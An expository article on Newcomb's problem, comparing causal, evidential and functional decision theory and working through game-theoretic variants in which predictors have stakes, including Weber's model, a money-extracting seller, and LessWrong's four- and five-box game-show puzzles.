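# Whether predictors who set incentives gain from precommitment in multi-player games

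## Newcomb's problem and the terms used here

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. A predictor forecasts what a person will choose and sets out rewards based on that forecast, and the person then chooses between them. Philosophers mostly use the problem to test rival theories of rational choice, which does not require the predictor to care about the outcome. If the predictor does care, the problem becomes a game, and it matters whether the predictor commits to a rule for setting rewards before making its forecast or decides on the rewards afterwards.

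Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state Newcomb's problem with the usual amounts. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only B ("one-boxing"), and she keeps what is inside. A predictor with a record of 99% correct predictions put the $1,000,000 in B if and only if it expected her to one-box. The predictor has since left, and nobody can change what is in the boxes.

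Suppose the 99% holds for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The expected values, given each act, are then:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

By this calculation, one-boxing comes out ahead even if the predictor is much less accurate than that. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, puts the break-even accuracy at 50.05%. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were 60% accurate, but Neal doubts this.

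The case for two-boxing starts from the fact that B is already either full or empty. Let p be the probability that it is full. One-boxing has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has one of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever p is. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick presented two ways of reasoning that both seem valid. They differ in the probability that B is full, which is 99% for one-boxing and 1% for two-boxing in the first calculation but p for both in the second.

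### Three theories of choice

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the chooser picks the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed whatever the act cannot cause. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, she maximises E(V | do(act = a)), where V is the value of the outcome and "do" means setting the act to a, recomputing everything causally downstream of it, and leaving the rest unchanged. The contents of B are not downstream of her choice, so p does not change, and taking A as well adds $1,000. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning too, so it usually leaves B empty and the CDT chooser usually gets $1,000. Defenders of CDT accept this, but reply that she never could have got the million, because by the time she chose she could have only $1,000 or nothing, and she took the $1,000.

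Evidential decision theory (EDT) does not use the intervention. The chooser maximises E(V | act = a), the value she would expect on learning that she had done a. This comes to $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she one-boxes. EDT has trouble with the smoking lesion, a case in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is then evidence of having the lesion, so on the standard reading an EDT chooser abstains, although abstaining does nothing to protect her. Almost everyone thinks she should smoke. Some defenders of EDT reply that she already knows about her craving, so she learns nothing more by acting on it.

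Under functional decision theory (FDT), the successor of timeless decision theory (TDT), the chooser treats her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would have the best results, given that someone else may be running or modelling the same procedure. She maximises E(V | do(FDT = a)), where the intervention is on the procedure's output, "FDT", rather than on the movement of her hand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other's display, but it would be incoherent to suppose that they give different answers to 6288 + 1048. They call this link subjunctive dependence. When the chooser imagines two-boxing, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it, so she gets the same two expected values as under EDT and one-boxes. In the smoking lesion case, she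 smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT is incomplete. It requires the chooser to consider what would follow if a procedure gave an output that it logically cannot give. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of such reasoning, or a method for finding out from observation which things depend on a procedure's output. This matters little in Newcomb's problem, which stipulates the dependence, but it could matter more when several parties are modelling one another.

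All three theories recommend the same act when that act causes everything that correlates with it. This condition fails when there is a predictor, because the prediction correlates with the act but isn't caused by it. When the chooser imagines acting otherwise, EDT includes every correlation with her act. CDT includes only the correlations her act produces, and FDT also includes those that arise through her decision procedure.

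EDT and FDT also lead to different choices when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor fills B if and only if it expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. A chooser who sees the million gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, so she takes both under CDT and EDT. Under FDT she leaves the $1,000, because the predictor was responding to her policy, a rule for what she does in each situation she might face, and a policy of taking both boxes would almost always have left B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to formulate FDT as a choice among policies, and they note that this matters in some problems with several agents.

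The camps agree that if the chooser can bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, she should. Yudkowsky (2008) notes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that binding herself then causes the predictor to fill B. The camps disagree about the chooser who has not bound herself. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if it would have been rational to bind oneself, it is rational to act as though one had. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist whom Yudkowsky quotes, replies that a two-boxer may well wish she had been the one-boxing type, because she would then have faced better options, but it does not follow that she should leave money behind given the options she has.

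Neal wrote in August 2026 that the one-player problem was still unsettled after fifty-seven years of debate. His own answer depends on how the predictor works. He favors taking both boxes if it forecasts from statistics about groups of people, but only one if it simulates the chooser's thoughts so closely that she cannot tell whether she is the simulation. He argues that CDT gives the right answer in both cases, because a simulated chooser who wants the real one to do well can, by taking one box, cause the predictor to fill it.

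### Games, threats and commitments

When two or more parties care about the result, the terms come from game theory. For example, suppose a newcomer is deciding whether to open a second shop in a town that has one. The incumbent, who owns the existing shop, can share the market with her or start a price war. Each cell of the table lists the newcomer's payoff first and the incumbent's second.

| | Incumbent shares | Incumbent fights |
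|---|---|---|
| Newcomer enters | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Newcomer stays out | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff she can get against the other players' strategies. If the newcomer enters, the incumbent's best reply is to share, for 2 instead of 0. If the incumbent is going to fight, the newcomer's best reply is to stay out. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the rest. Without randomisation, the game in the table has two Nash equilibria. In one, the newcomer enters and the incumbent shares. In the other, the newcomer stays out because the incumbent plans to fight, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning this because the fight never happens.

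Whether the plan to fight is believable depends on the order of play. In simultaneous play, each player moves without knowing the other's move, and both equilibria remain possible. In sequential play, one player moves and the other sees that move before responding. If the newcomer moves first and opens her shop, a price war would give the incumbent 0 and sharing would give it 2, so the incumbent will share, whatever it said beforehand. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. This requirement excludes threats that a player would not carry out. Working backwards from the last move shows that only entering and sharing meets this requirement.

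Commitment changes the result again. To commit, or precommit, is to bind oneself irreversibly to a move or a rule before others settle theirs. Suppose the incumbent signs a contract that forces it into a price war if anyone opens a second shop, and the newcomer reads the contract before she decides. She would now get −1 by entering and 0 by staying out, so she stays out, and the incumbent collects 5 instead of the 2 it would have had if it had made no commitment and waited for its turn. The incumbent has become the leader, the player who commits first, and the newcomer is the follower, who answers the commitment with a best reply. The contract binds the incumbent to a policy ("if she enters, fight"), but because she stays out, the incumbent never has to fight the price war, which would lower its own payoff.

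In some games, committing to a move hurts the player who does it. Suppose two players each lay down a coin, and one takes both coins if the faces match while the other takes both if they differ. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who openly commits to heads will lose. No pair of fixed moves is a Nash equilibrium, because one player would always gain by switching. In equilibrium, both players use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities, in this case heads half the time. A player can openly commit to those odds without losing anything by it, provided the opponent cannot predict which face will come up.

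That proviso needs care when the game includes a predictor. Nozick ruled out randomising for the chooser by stipulating that the predictor leaves B empty if she tries it. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated because randomising is ordinary in other games, though he adds that a chooser in the standard problem has no particular reason to randomise.

### Logical time

In the shop game, the order of moves in time and what each player sees determine who responds to whom. In Newcomb's problem, the order in time can mislead. Suppose the predictor fills the boxes on Monday and the chooser picks on Tuesday. The predictor acts earlier, but its act depends on hers, because a reliable predictor would have left B empty if her way of deciding led to two boxes. Logical time orders decisions by this dependence instead of by date. One decision comes before another in logical time if whoever makes the second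 takes the first as given. By that standard, Tuesday's choice comes first and Monday's filling of the boxes is the response. This doesn't require anything to travel backwards in time, because the predictor worked on Monday from a model of the reasoning that the chooser carries out on Tuesday. An imperfect model weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it. A CDT chooser can accept all of this and still treat the contents of B as given when she decides, so in her own reasoning she is the one who responds. With more players, who counts as first is open to dispute.

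### Predictors with something at stake

Standard statements of the problem deliberately leave out the predictor's interests. One of Neal's conditions is that the chooser does not care about the predictor's wealth. In the LessWrong wiki's entry, *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor is an alien named Omega that adds a dollar's worth of clean electricity to the world economy for every dollar it uses, so that nobody has to pay for the prize. A host, by contrast, is a predictor that cares which box the chooser picks and can decide what to put in it. A host could commit to a rule for its rewards before the other players settle anything, as the shopkeeper did with the contract, or it could wait, predict the chooser, and set its rewards in response. In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about predictors takes place, participants asked which a host should do in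 a game with several hosts and a single chooser.

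## One predictor who sets the reward

The standard version of Newcomb's problem assumes that the predictor keeps its promise to fill box B when it expects one-boxing. But a predictor with something at stake may have a reason to break that promise, even when no other predictors are competing for the chooser.

### The temptation not to pay

Suppose the host gains $3,000,000 if the chooser one-boxes and must pay the $1,000,000 in B, while someone else provides the $1,000 in A. Each cell lists the chooser's payoff first and the host's second.

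| | Host fills B | Host leaves B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes only B | $1,000,000, $2,000,000 | $0, $3,000,000 |
| Chooser takes both | $1,001,000, −$1,000,000 | $1,000, $0 |

Suppose the host is sure the chooser will one-box. She cannot see inside B, so she will take it even if it is empty, and the host keeps an extra million by leaving it empty. The host would also leave B empty if it had predicted two-boxing, so it never fills the box. A chooser who works this out takes both boxes for the $1,000, and the host gets nothing. Both would have preferred the top left cell. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both defect than when neither does.

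Choosing by EDT or FDT doesn't help here, because the case for one-boxing under either theory depends on the predictor acting on its prediction. Nintil's *Oneboxing and twoboxing in Newcomb's dilemma* includes a variant in which the predictor always leaves the opaque box empty, so one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000. However accurate this predictor is, the chooser has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

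The host can therefore gain from a commitment. Suppose it signs a contract that forces it to fill B whenever it predicts one-boxing, and the chooser knows this. A chooser who would one-box in the standard problem now one-boxes here, and the host ends up with $2,000,000 instead of nothing. A CDT chooser still takes both boxes, because the contract doesn't make the contents depend causally on her act. The host foresees this and leaves B empty, so the contract neither earns nor costs it anything.

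Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, found a practical Newcomb problem in the theory of rational expectations, which holds that people correctly anticipate government policy. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, recounts Broome's example. If a government expands the money supply, employment rises if people don't expect it (the government's best outcome), and inflation follows if they do (third best). If it holds back, nothing changes if people expected that (second best), but a recession follows if they expected expansion (worst). Expanding is better for the government whatever people expect, so they expect it, and the result is inflation. A binding promise to hold back would have secured the second-best outcome.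 Here the government is the chooser and the public is the predictor. But a host with money at stake is in the government's position too, because the chooser is predicting the host's behavior when guessing what is in B, and a host that predicts one-boxing but keeps the million is reasoning as a two-boxer does.

The temptation to leave B empty disappears if filling it costs the host nothing, as with the alien Omega, whose prizes pay for themselves. Even the slightest preference for keeping its word is then enough to make the host fill B. The temptation also disappears if the host only wants to be right, provided that being right means the contents of B match the player's choice. A host that cared only about whether its private forecast was correct could predict one-boxing correctly and still keep the money.

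### Weber's model

Weber, an economist, gives the predictor this second motive and treats Newcomb's problem as a game between it and the chooser. Box A holds r and box B holds either R or nothing, where R is larger than r. Play runs over three dates, which Weber numbers 1, 1.5 and 2:

- At date 1, the host puts R or nothing in B and announces that B will hold R if and only if the chooser takes only B.
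- At date 1.5, the chooser takes B alone or both boxes without having seen what the host did.
- At date 2, the host may get the chance to observe her choice and change what is in B. The chooser believes that this happens with probability p, and the host knows her p.

The host's payoff is −1 if the final contents contradict its announcement and 0 if they match it. The payoff doesn't depend on money. Weber also keeps Nozick's rule against randomising.

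Weber solves the game backwards. If the host gets to act at date 2, it fills B after one-boxing and empties it after two-boxing, since anything else would make its announcement false. Now take a risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about her expected winnings, and let x be the amount that the host put in B at date 1. Her expected payoffs are:

- One-boxing: (1 − p)x + pR
- Two-boxing: r + (1 − p)x

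The term (1 − p)x appears in both expected payoffs, so she can ignore it and needn't guess what the host did at date 1. One-boxing is at least as good when pR ≥ r, or p ≥ r/R. With the usual sums, this gives the threshold Weber reports, $1,000/$1,000,000 = 0.001, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that the host can still respond is enough for her to leave A behind.

The host knows p, so at date 1 it fills B if p is at least 0.001 and otherwise leaves it empty. Its prediction is right in either case. The host only has to be able to work out the equilibrium, so it needs no track record or special insight into her mind. Weber's host also predicts for free, unlike a predictor that has to pay to simulate its opponent.

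The threshold of p = 0.001 expresses the same requirement as Neal's break-even accuracy of 50.05%. A predictor that sees the choice with probability p and otherwise tosses a fair coin is right with probability p + (1 − p)/2, which is 50.05% when p is 0.001. Weber stresses, though, that p is not the host's accuracy, which is 100% in the model's equilibrium at every value of p. If the host didn't know p and faced a population whose beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it could always fill B and still be right 99.9% of the time.

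Weber also interprets p as a scale of the host's commitment to the amount it placed at date 1. The chooser gets $1,000 when the host is fully committed (p = 0) and $1,000,000 when it is not committed at all (p = 1), so she benefits from the host's inability to commit. *Newcomb's Paradox Resolved!*, a summary from Weber's university, EPFL, also links high commitment ability to a low payoff for the chooser.

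This result differs from the earlier example, in which a contract helped both sides, because the host commits to something different. The contract binds it to a rule that depends on its prediction of her, while Weber's fully committed host has fixed an amount and can no longer respond to anything she does. Weber's host gets 0 in either case, so it has no preference. A host that also slightly preferred her to one-box would want her to believe that it could still respond. On these assumptions, keeping the ability to respond is better for the host than fixing the amount early.

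The conclusion changes once the host pays with its own money. Let K be the dollar value to the host of having its announcement come true. If the host can act at date 2 and sees that she has taken only B, filling the box costs it R and leaving it empty costs it K, so it fills the box only if K is larger than R. If K is smaller, it leaves B empty whatever she did, so she does best to take both boxes at every value of p. Weber requires the host to have "just the slightest interest in making correct predictions", but also to have no other pursuits, and a host that wants to keep its million dollars does not meet that second condition.

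It is also doubtful that the model resolves the original problem. In the usual story, the predictor has left before the chooser decides. A two-boxer can take that literally, set p to 0 and keep her answer. One-boxers usually believe that the predictor's earlier act already depended on how the chooser decides, not that the predictor will come back. Weber offers an equivalent version with two types of host, one that can condition its action on the chooser's and one that moves without knowing hers. In this version, p is the probability she assigns to facing the first type. This is closer to the one-boxers' view, but the two camps disagree about whether a reliable prediction should count as knowing her action.

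### The risk-seeking chooser

Weber's host can't guarantee a correct prediction in one case, when the chooser is risk-seeking, meaning that she prefers a gamble to its expected value in cash. What she thinks the host did at date 1 does matter in this case. Her utility from money is u, scaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(R) = 1.

If she expects B to be empty at date 1, two-boxing gives her r for certain, while one-boxing gives her a chance p of R. She one-boxes when p is at least q₀ = u(r). If she expects B to be full, one-boxing gives her R for certain, while two-boxing is a gamble between r + R and r. She then one-boxes when p is at least q₁ = (u(r + R) − 1)/(u(r + R) − u(r)). Both thresholds equal r/R for a risk-neutral chooser, but q₀ is lower than q₁ for a risk-seeking one. The problem arises when p lies between them, because she then one-boxes if she expects B to be empty and two-boxes if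 she expects it to be full.

For example, let her utility be the square of the amount in millions, and suppose p is 0.001. Then q₀ is 0.000001 and q₁ is about 0.002. If she thinks B is empty, she gives up the certain $1,000 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of the million, so she one-boxes and the host was wrong to leave B empty. If she thinks B is full, she risks the million for an extra $1,000, so she two-boxes and the host was wrong to fill it. As in matching pennies, no pair of fixed moves is stable.

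There is still a Nash equilibrium in fixed strategies. The host leaves B empty at both dates, even if the chooser one-boxes and it could still fill the box, so she takes both boxes. The host predicts correctly, but the equilibrium depends on a threat it wouldn't carry out. If she did one-box and the host could still act, it would fill B to avoid being wrong. The equilibrium therefore isn't subgame-perfect, and a host that wanted to rely on it would have to commit to leaving B empty. Perfect prediction requires no such threat when the chooser is risk-neutral or risk-averse.

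### Two answers from two games

In Weber's model, the chooser may be unsure whether the host can respond to her. Wolpert and Benford trace the whole paradox to people making opposite assumptions about whether the host can respond (*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, 2010). Benford, a physicist who worked with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb would have taken only B, asking "why fight a God-like being?"

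Let y be the choice and g the prediction. Wolpert and Benford give the two standard answers to two imaginary reasoners, Fearful and Realist, who divide up the probabilities differently:

- Fearful assumes that the host controls P(g | y), the probability of each prediction given each choice, while the chooser controls P(y). With a perfect predictor, she gets $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing, so she should one-box.
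- Realist assumes that the host controls P(g), the probability of each prediction, while the chooser controls P(y | g), which she must make the same for every g because she can't see the prediction. Two-boxing then adds $1,000 whatever the host predicted.

These assumptions cannot both hold. Suppose the host predicts one-boxing with probability s, regardless of what the chooser does. It is then right with probability s if the chooser one-boxes and 1 − s if the chooser two-boxes. These probabilities add up to 1, so they can't both be 99%, or even 51%. The only exception is when the chooser is certain to make one of the choices, because the host then never has to be right about the other. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, because the conflict arises at any accuracy above one half. They kept this diagnosis in a later version of the paper, *The lesson of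 Newcomb's paradox* (2013).

Fearful's and Realist's assumptions correspond to different orders of play. In conventional game theory, Fearful's reasoning requires a game in which the chooser moves first and the host responds after observing her, although the story has the host moving first. Realist's reasoning fits a game in which the chooser and the host move without seeing each other's moves. Wolpert and Benford point out that the host could make its "prediction" the day after the choice without changing the mathematics. Fearful would then expect the host to see what she had done, while Realist would believe that she could hide it.

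*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) reaches a similar diagnosis by considering what would have happened if the chooser had acted otherwise. A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 thinks that the prediction was correct, but that she could have made it wrong by taking only one box and would then have left with nothing. A one-boxer who leaves with $1 million thinks that if she had taken both boxes, the predictor would have anticipated that too.

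Wolpert and Benford hold that Newcomb's question has no answer until someone specifies which of two games is being played, and that nobody can play both at once. A chooser can still be uncertain which game she is in, and Weber's p can represent that uncertainty, with p = 1 for Fearful's game and p = 0 for Realist's. Wolpert and Benford's two games also leave out the FDT reading, in which the prediction can be accurate even though the host never observes the choice.

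An earlier version, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), claims that both players' utility functions are irrelevant to the contradiction. That is fair as an account of where the two arguments differ, but it doesn't settle whether a host would fill the box, because in the paper's analysis the million follows automatically from the prediction. A host would have to put the money there, so the host's interests matter to that question.

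### A seller who profits from prediction

In the next example, the host wants to take the chooser's money. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may purchase one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and she and the buyer both believe that her prediction is accurate with probability 0.75.

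Whichever box he buys, it holds $3 with probability 0.25. On average, the seller makes $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on the sale, and the buyer loses the same amount. He could decline both boxes and lose nothing, as he would under EDT.

A CDT buyer still buys a box. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities, before he decides, that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. He therefore values that box at $1.50 or more, and since his purchase can't change what the seller did yesterday, he expects to gain at least $0.50 by paying $1 for it. Once he has paid, he takes his choice as evidence, agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and regrets the purchase.

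The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) works. At 55% accuracy, the range is $2 to about $2.22. With $2.10 in the boxes, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents and the seller expects 5.5 cents.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the offer so that the loss is certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller lets the buyer pay $0.20 to avoid Tuesday's offer. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. If he could commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday, he would keep the $0.20, but they stipulate that he can't.

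They call the basic offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. One defence is that the buyer could make money on average by tossing a coin whose result the seller can't predict. The seller could respond by filling neither box if she foresees a coin toss, but a CDT buyer who suspects that both boxes are empty may not buy at all. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider a seller who can observe whether the buyer randomises and removes the money if he does. Tossing the coin now causes a loss, so he goes back to choosing a box without it. Another possible defence is that the buyer could consider several probability distributions and judge each box by the worst of them. He would then decline the offer, though he would still two-box in Newcomb's problem.

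This all assumes that the seller fills the boxes as she says. Suppose she keeps whatever is in the boxes she doesn't sell. If she follows her rule, she earns $1 on a sale and expects to pay out $0.75 in prize money, but she could keep the whole dollar by secretly leaving both boxes empty. A CDT buyer who foresaw this would value both boxes at nothing and refuse to buy. He doesn't need to trust her completely. If he thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that she followed the rule, at least one box is still worth more than $1 to him. But the scheme fails if he doesn't trust her enough, so the rule has to work as a commitment. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate this commitment by insisting that the buyer knows all the rules of the game.

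They also mention a version in which an outside predictor fills the boxes and the seller never looks inside. They introduce it to answer the objection that the seller knows more than the buyer, but it also means that the seller, who would gain by not filling the boxes, is no longer responsible for filling them.

The seller is less tempted to cheat than the host in Newcomb's problem, who has promised a million, and her temptation shrinks as her predictions improve. She pays out only when she is wrong, so cheating saves her $3 × (1 − accuracy) on each sale, or nothing if she predicts perfectly. The host pays out after correct predictions, so better prediction does not reduce the savings from leaving the box empty.

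## Several hosts and one chooser: the rules and the outcomes

When there are several hosts, the contents of the boxes depend on how the hosts compete. In 2022 the LessWrong user eva_ described two such games in the post "Two New Newcomb Variants" and answered objections in comments (listed under *All of eva_'s Comments + Replies*). Both games are imaginary game shows in which four superintelligent hosts predict a human player. The hosts only want to beat each other, and the post doesn't mention any cost to them for the money they put in the boxes.

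The post says that in these games the best choice and the best policy are opposites. Once the money is in the boxes, the chooser does best to take the fullest one. But if the hosts expect her to do that, they may put very little money in any box.

### The four-box game

The rules of the first game are:

- Four transparent boxes stand in a row, each with $1 inside at the start.
- Each of the four hosts has its own box and wins if the chooser takes it.
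- Before the chooser enters, each host may put $100 into any or all of the other three boxes. It can't alter its own.
- The chooser sees what is in every box and takes one.

A box can end up with $1, $101, $201 or $301. A host can only add money to its rivals' boxes, and whether that helps or hurts the host depends on how the chooser picks.

A CDT chooser takes the fullest box and breaks ties at random. The hosts give nothing, because giving $100 to a rival would help the rival win, so every box holds $1 and she gets $1. Each host wins a quarter of the time, and would never win if it gave $100 to one rival. The post leaves out other Nash equilibria. For example, if three hosts all put $100 in the fourth host's box, none of the three can win by withholding its own $100. But no host has a reason to start this, because giving money to a rival never helps a host with this chooser.

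An FDT chooser picks the policy that would lead the hosts to put in the most money, which is to take one of the boxes with the least. Each host then wants its rivals' boxes to be fuller than its own, so it puts $100 in each of its three rivals' boxes. Every box holds $1 + 3 × $100 = $301, the most the rules allow. If a host withheld $100 from one rival, that rival's box would hold $201 and the chooser would take it, so no host gains by withholding money.

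The chooser loses no money by following this policy of taking the emptiest box, because all the boxes hold the same amount. The policy works like the incumbent's contract to fight a price war, which keeps the newcomer out without a price war. She would lose money only if a host made a mistake. For example, if three boxes held $301 and one held $201, she would have to take the $201.

This also means she has little to gain by deceiving the hosts. In Newcomb's problem, a player who convinces the predictor that she will one-box and then takes both boxes gets an extra $1,000. Discussing predictors in general, eva_ argues that a player has no reason to be honest if she is at least as confident in her best deception as in her ability to show her honesty. But in the four-box game, someone who pretended to have the FDT policy and then took the fullest box would still get $301.

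According to the philosopher Schwarz's summary of the case for FDT, its supporters judge a pattern of behavior by how good it is for the agent. By that standard, $301 is better than $1. A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that nobody facing four $1 boxes could have had more.

One commenter suggested that the chooser take the second-fullest box instead, to lose less if a host made a mistake. Another objected that with four boxes the second-fullest is also the third-emptiest, so a host has as much reason to avoid being too low as to avoid being too high. The objection is right if the chooser ranks the boxes, puts ties in random order and takes the second. Suppose all four boxes would hold $301. A host that withholds $100 from two rivals leaves its own box and one other at $301 and the other two at $201. This raises its chance of coming second from a quarter to a half,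 so it has reason to abandon the pattern that gave the chooser $301.

### Weighing the boxes in pairs

As in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, EDT recommends the same choice as CDT once the chooser has seen the contents, because she can't learn anything more about them from her choice. She takes the fullest box, so the hosts leave $1 in each.

The post's EDT chooser avoids this by putting on a blindfold before she walks on stage. She weighs the two left boxes together, then the two right boxes. If one pair is heavier, she takes a box from it at random, and if they weigh the same, she takes any of the four at random. Each host now wants its own pair to be heavy. It can't add to its own box, so it puts $100 in its partner's box and nothing in the other pair's boxes. Each box then holds $101 and each pair $202, so she leaves with $101. If a host gave its partner nothing, its pair would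 hold only $102, and she would choose from the other pair.

David Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends "managing the news", or acting to get good news rather than good results, and so "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis about EDT but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it, because other theories also recommend one-boxing. The blindfold is closer to what Lewis had in mind, since the chooser is refusing free information. If she puts it on after the hosts have acted, it can't add money to any box. She wears it because being someone who would wear it is evidence that the boxes contain more.

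Chris_Leong, another LessWrong user, argued that the comparison was unfair because the post let the EDT chooser blindfold herself and precommit to a rule about pairs while denying the CDT chooser anything similar. eva_ replied that the EDT chooser doesn't precommit to anything and simply does what looks best at each step. After she learns that the left pair is heavier, she expects a box from it to hold half the pair's weight, more than she would expect from a box in the right pair, so she has no reason to abandon the plan. Chris_Leong accepted this and withdrew the claim about precommitment.

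Both of them still thought it somewhat unfair to allow only the EDT chooser a blindfold. According to eva_, a CDT chooser who learned the rules before the hosts made their predictions would put on an explosive collar that killed him unless he took the box with the least money. He would then get $301, as under FDT, and an EDT chooser given the same chance would do the same. The blindfold can be used with less notice, because the EDT chooser only has to learn the rules before she sees the boxes.

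Chris_Leong may have conceded too much, however, because the plan works only if the blindfold stays on. Suppose the chooser has weighed both pairs, found $202 in each, and can now take the blindfold off. The fullest box must hold at least $101, because the two boxes in a pair average $101. Looking therefore can't leave her worse off, and if the boxes in a pair are unequal, it lets her take the fuller one. If she expects even a small chance of that, she looks and takes the fullest box. The hosts would have foreseen this and put in nothing. She gets $101 only if she is unable to look after the weighing, so in that respect the blindfold does act as a commitment.

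The post invited readers to find a better plan for EDT, and a commenter suggested choosing from the lighter pair, with the boxes paired at random. If the hosts can't foresee the pairing, this gives the chooser $301:

- If every host gives $100 to each rival, both pairs weigh $602 and each host wins a quarter of the time.
- A host that withholds from all three rivals has $301 in its own box while the others hold $201. Its pair weighs $502 and the other $402, so it always loses.
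- A host that withholds from one or two rivals wins one time in six.

The random pairing is necessary. If the hosts knew the pairs in advance, each would withhold from its partner and give only to the two boxes in the other pair, so every box would hold $201.

The post's author at first doubted that an EDT chooser would go through with this plan, because if she knew that one pair was heavier, she would expect more money from it. The commenter answered that a difference in weight would mean that a host had made a mistake, and that her choice was evidence about which mistake it was. If she is someone who takes from the lighter pair, the hosts should have filled every box, so the mistake was probably to leave $100 out, and a box from the lighter pair holds $251 on average. If she is someone who takes from the heavier pair, the hosts should have given nothing, so the mistake was to put money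 in, and she gets about $101.

This persuaded the author, provided she only compares the pairs on a balance and never learns their exact weights. The exact weights would tell her how much money there was, so her choice would no longer be evidence about it. Using the balance also resolves the difficulty with removing the blindfold. As long as she doesn't know the totals, deciding to look would be evidence that the hosts had foreseen it and left $1 in each box, so she prefers to keep the blindfold on.

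### The five-box game

In the second game, the hosts compete to predict the chooser, and any of them may bet on any box. The rules are:

- There are four hosts and five transparent boxes.
- Each host bets on the box it thinks the chooser will take, and the show rewards the hosts that predict best.
- Each host has $100 and one grenade and may put them in any of the boxes. The other hosts don't know where it has put them.
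- A grenade kills a chooser who takes the box it is in. Since there are only four grenades, at least one box is always safe.
- The chooser sees the money and grenades in each box. She also learns which box each host bet on and which money and grenade came from which host.

The post gives no rule for ties. The calculations below assume a single prize, shared equally by the hosts that predicted correctly, or by all four if none did.

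A CDT chooser takes the box with the most money that has no grenade in it. Each host therefore picks a box at random, bets on it, puts its $100 there, and puts its grenade in one of the other four. The post gives the chooser's expected winnings as about $152. Dacyn, another commenter, thought the figure should be $100, but had assumed that the chooser takes a safe box at random.

The post's figure is correct. Each host's $100 is equally likely to be in any of the four boxes that don't contain that host's grenade, so each safe box has a one-in-four chance of holding it. The average amount in the fullest safe box then depends on how many boxes are safe.

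| Safe boxes | Probability | Average in the fullest safe box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | $100.00 |
| 2 | 57.6% | $154.69 |
| 3 | 22.4% | $187.50 |
| 4 | 0.8% | $212.50 |

Weighting these averages by their probabilities gives exactly $152, provided that the boxes start empty. The post mentions no starting money for this game.

The post's EDT chooser can't find a blindfold strategy that keeps her safe from the grenades, so she looks, takes the best box, and also expects $152. The post jokingly suggests that she could instead stay blindfolded, shout to an FDT adherent in the audience, and take whichever box the adherent recommends. EDT and CDT likewise agree with each other and disagree with FDT in Yudkowsky's *Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, a split that *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb’s Problem* describes as rare.

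The FDT chooser adopts a more complicated policy. She calls a host helpful, in effect, if it has put its grenade in box 5 and its money in box 1 or box 2. Her policy is then:

- Refuse any box that an unhelpful host has bet on.
- Among the remaining boxes, take the one with the most bets from helpful hosts.
- If there is a tie, take the box that is worth the most to her.

She sticks to this even if the box she takes has a grenade in it. The hosts foresee this, so they put their grenades in box 5. Each then bets on box 1 or box 2 and puts its money there too, hoping the others will choose the same one.

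If each host chooses between the two boxes by a fair coin toss, the split is 2–2 with probability 3/8, 3–1 with probability 1/2, and 4–0 with probability 1/8. The chooser gets $200, $300 or $400 respectively, so her expected winnings are $75 + $150 + $50 = $275, which matches the figure in the post. Dacyn's first guess of $200 would be right if the chooser took one of the two boxes at random.

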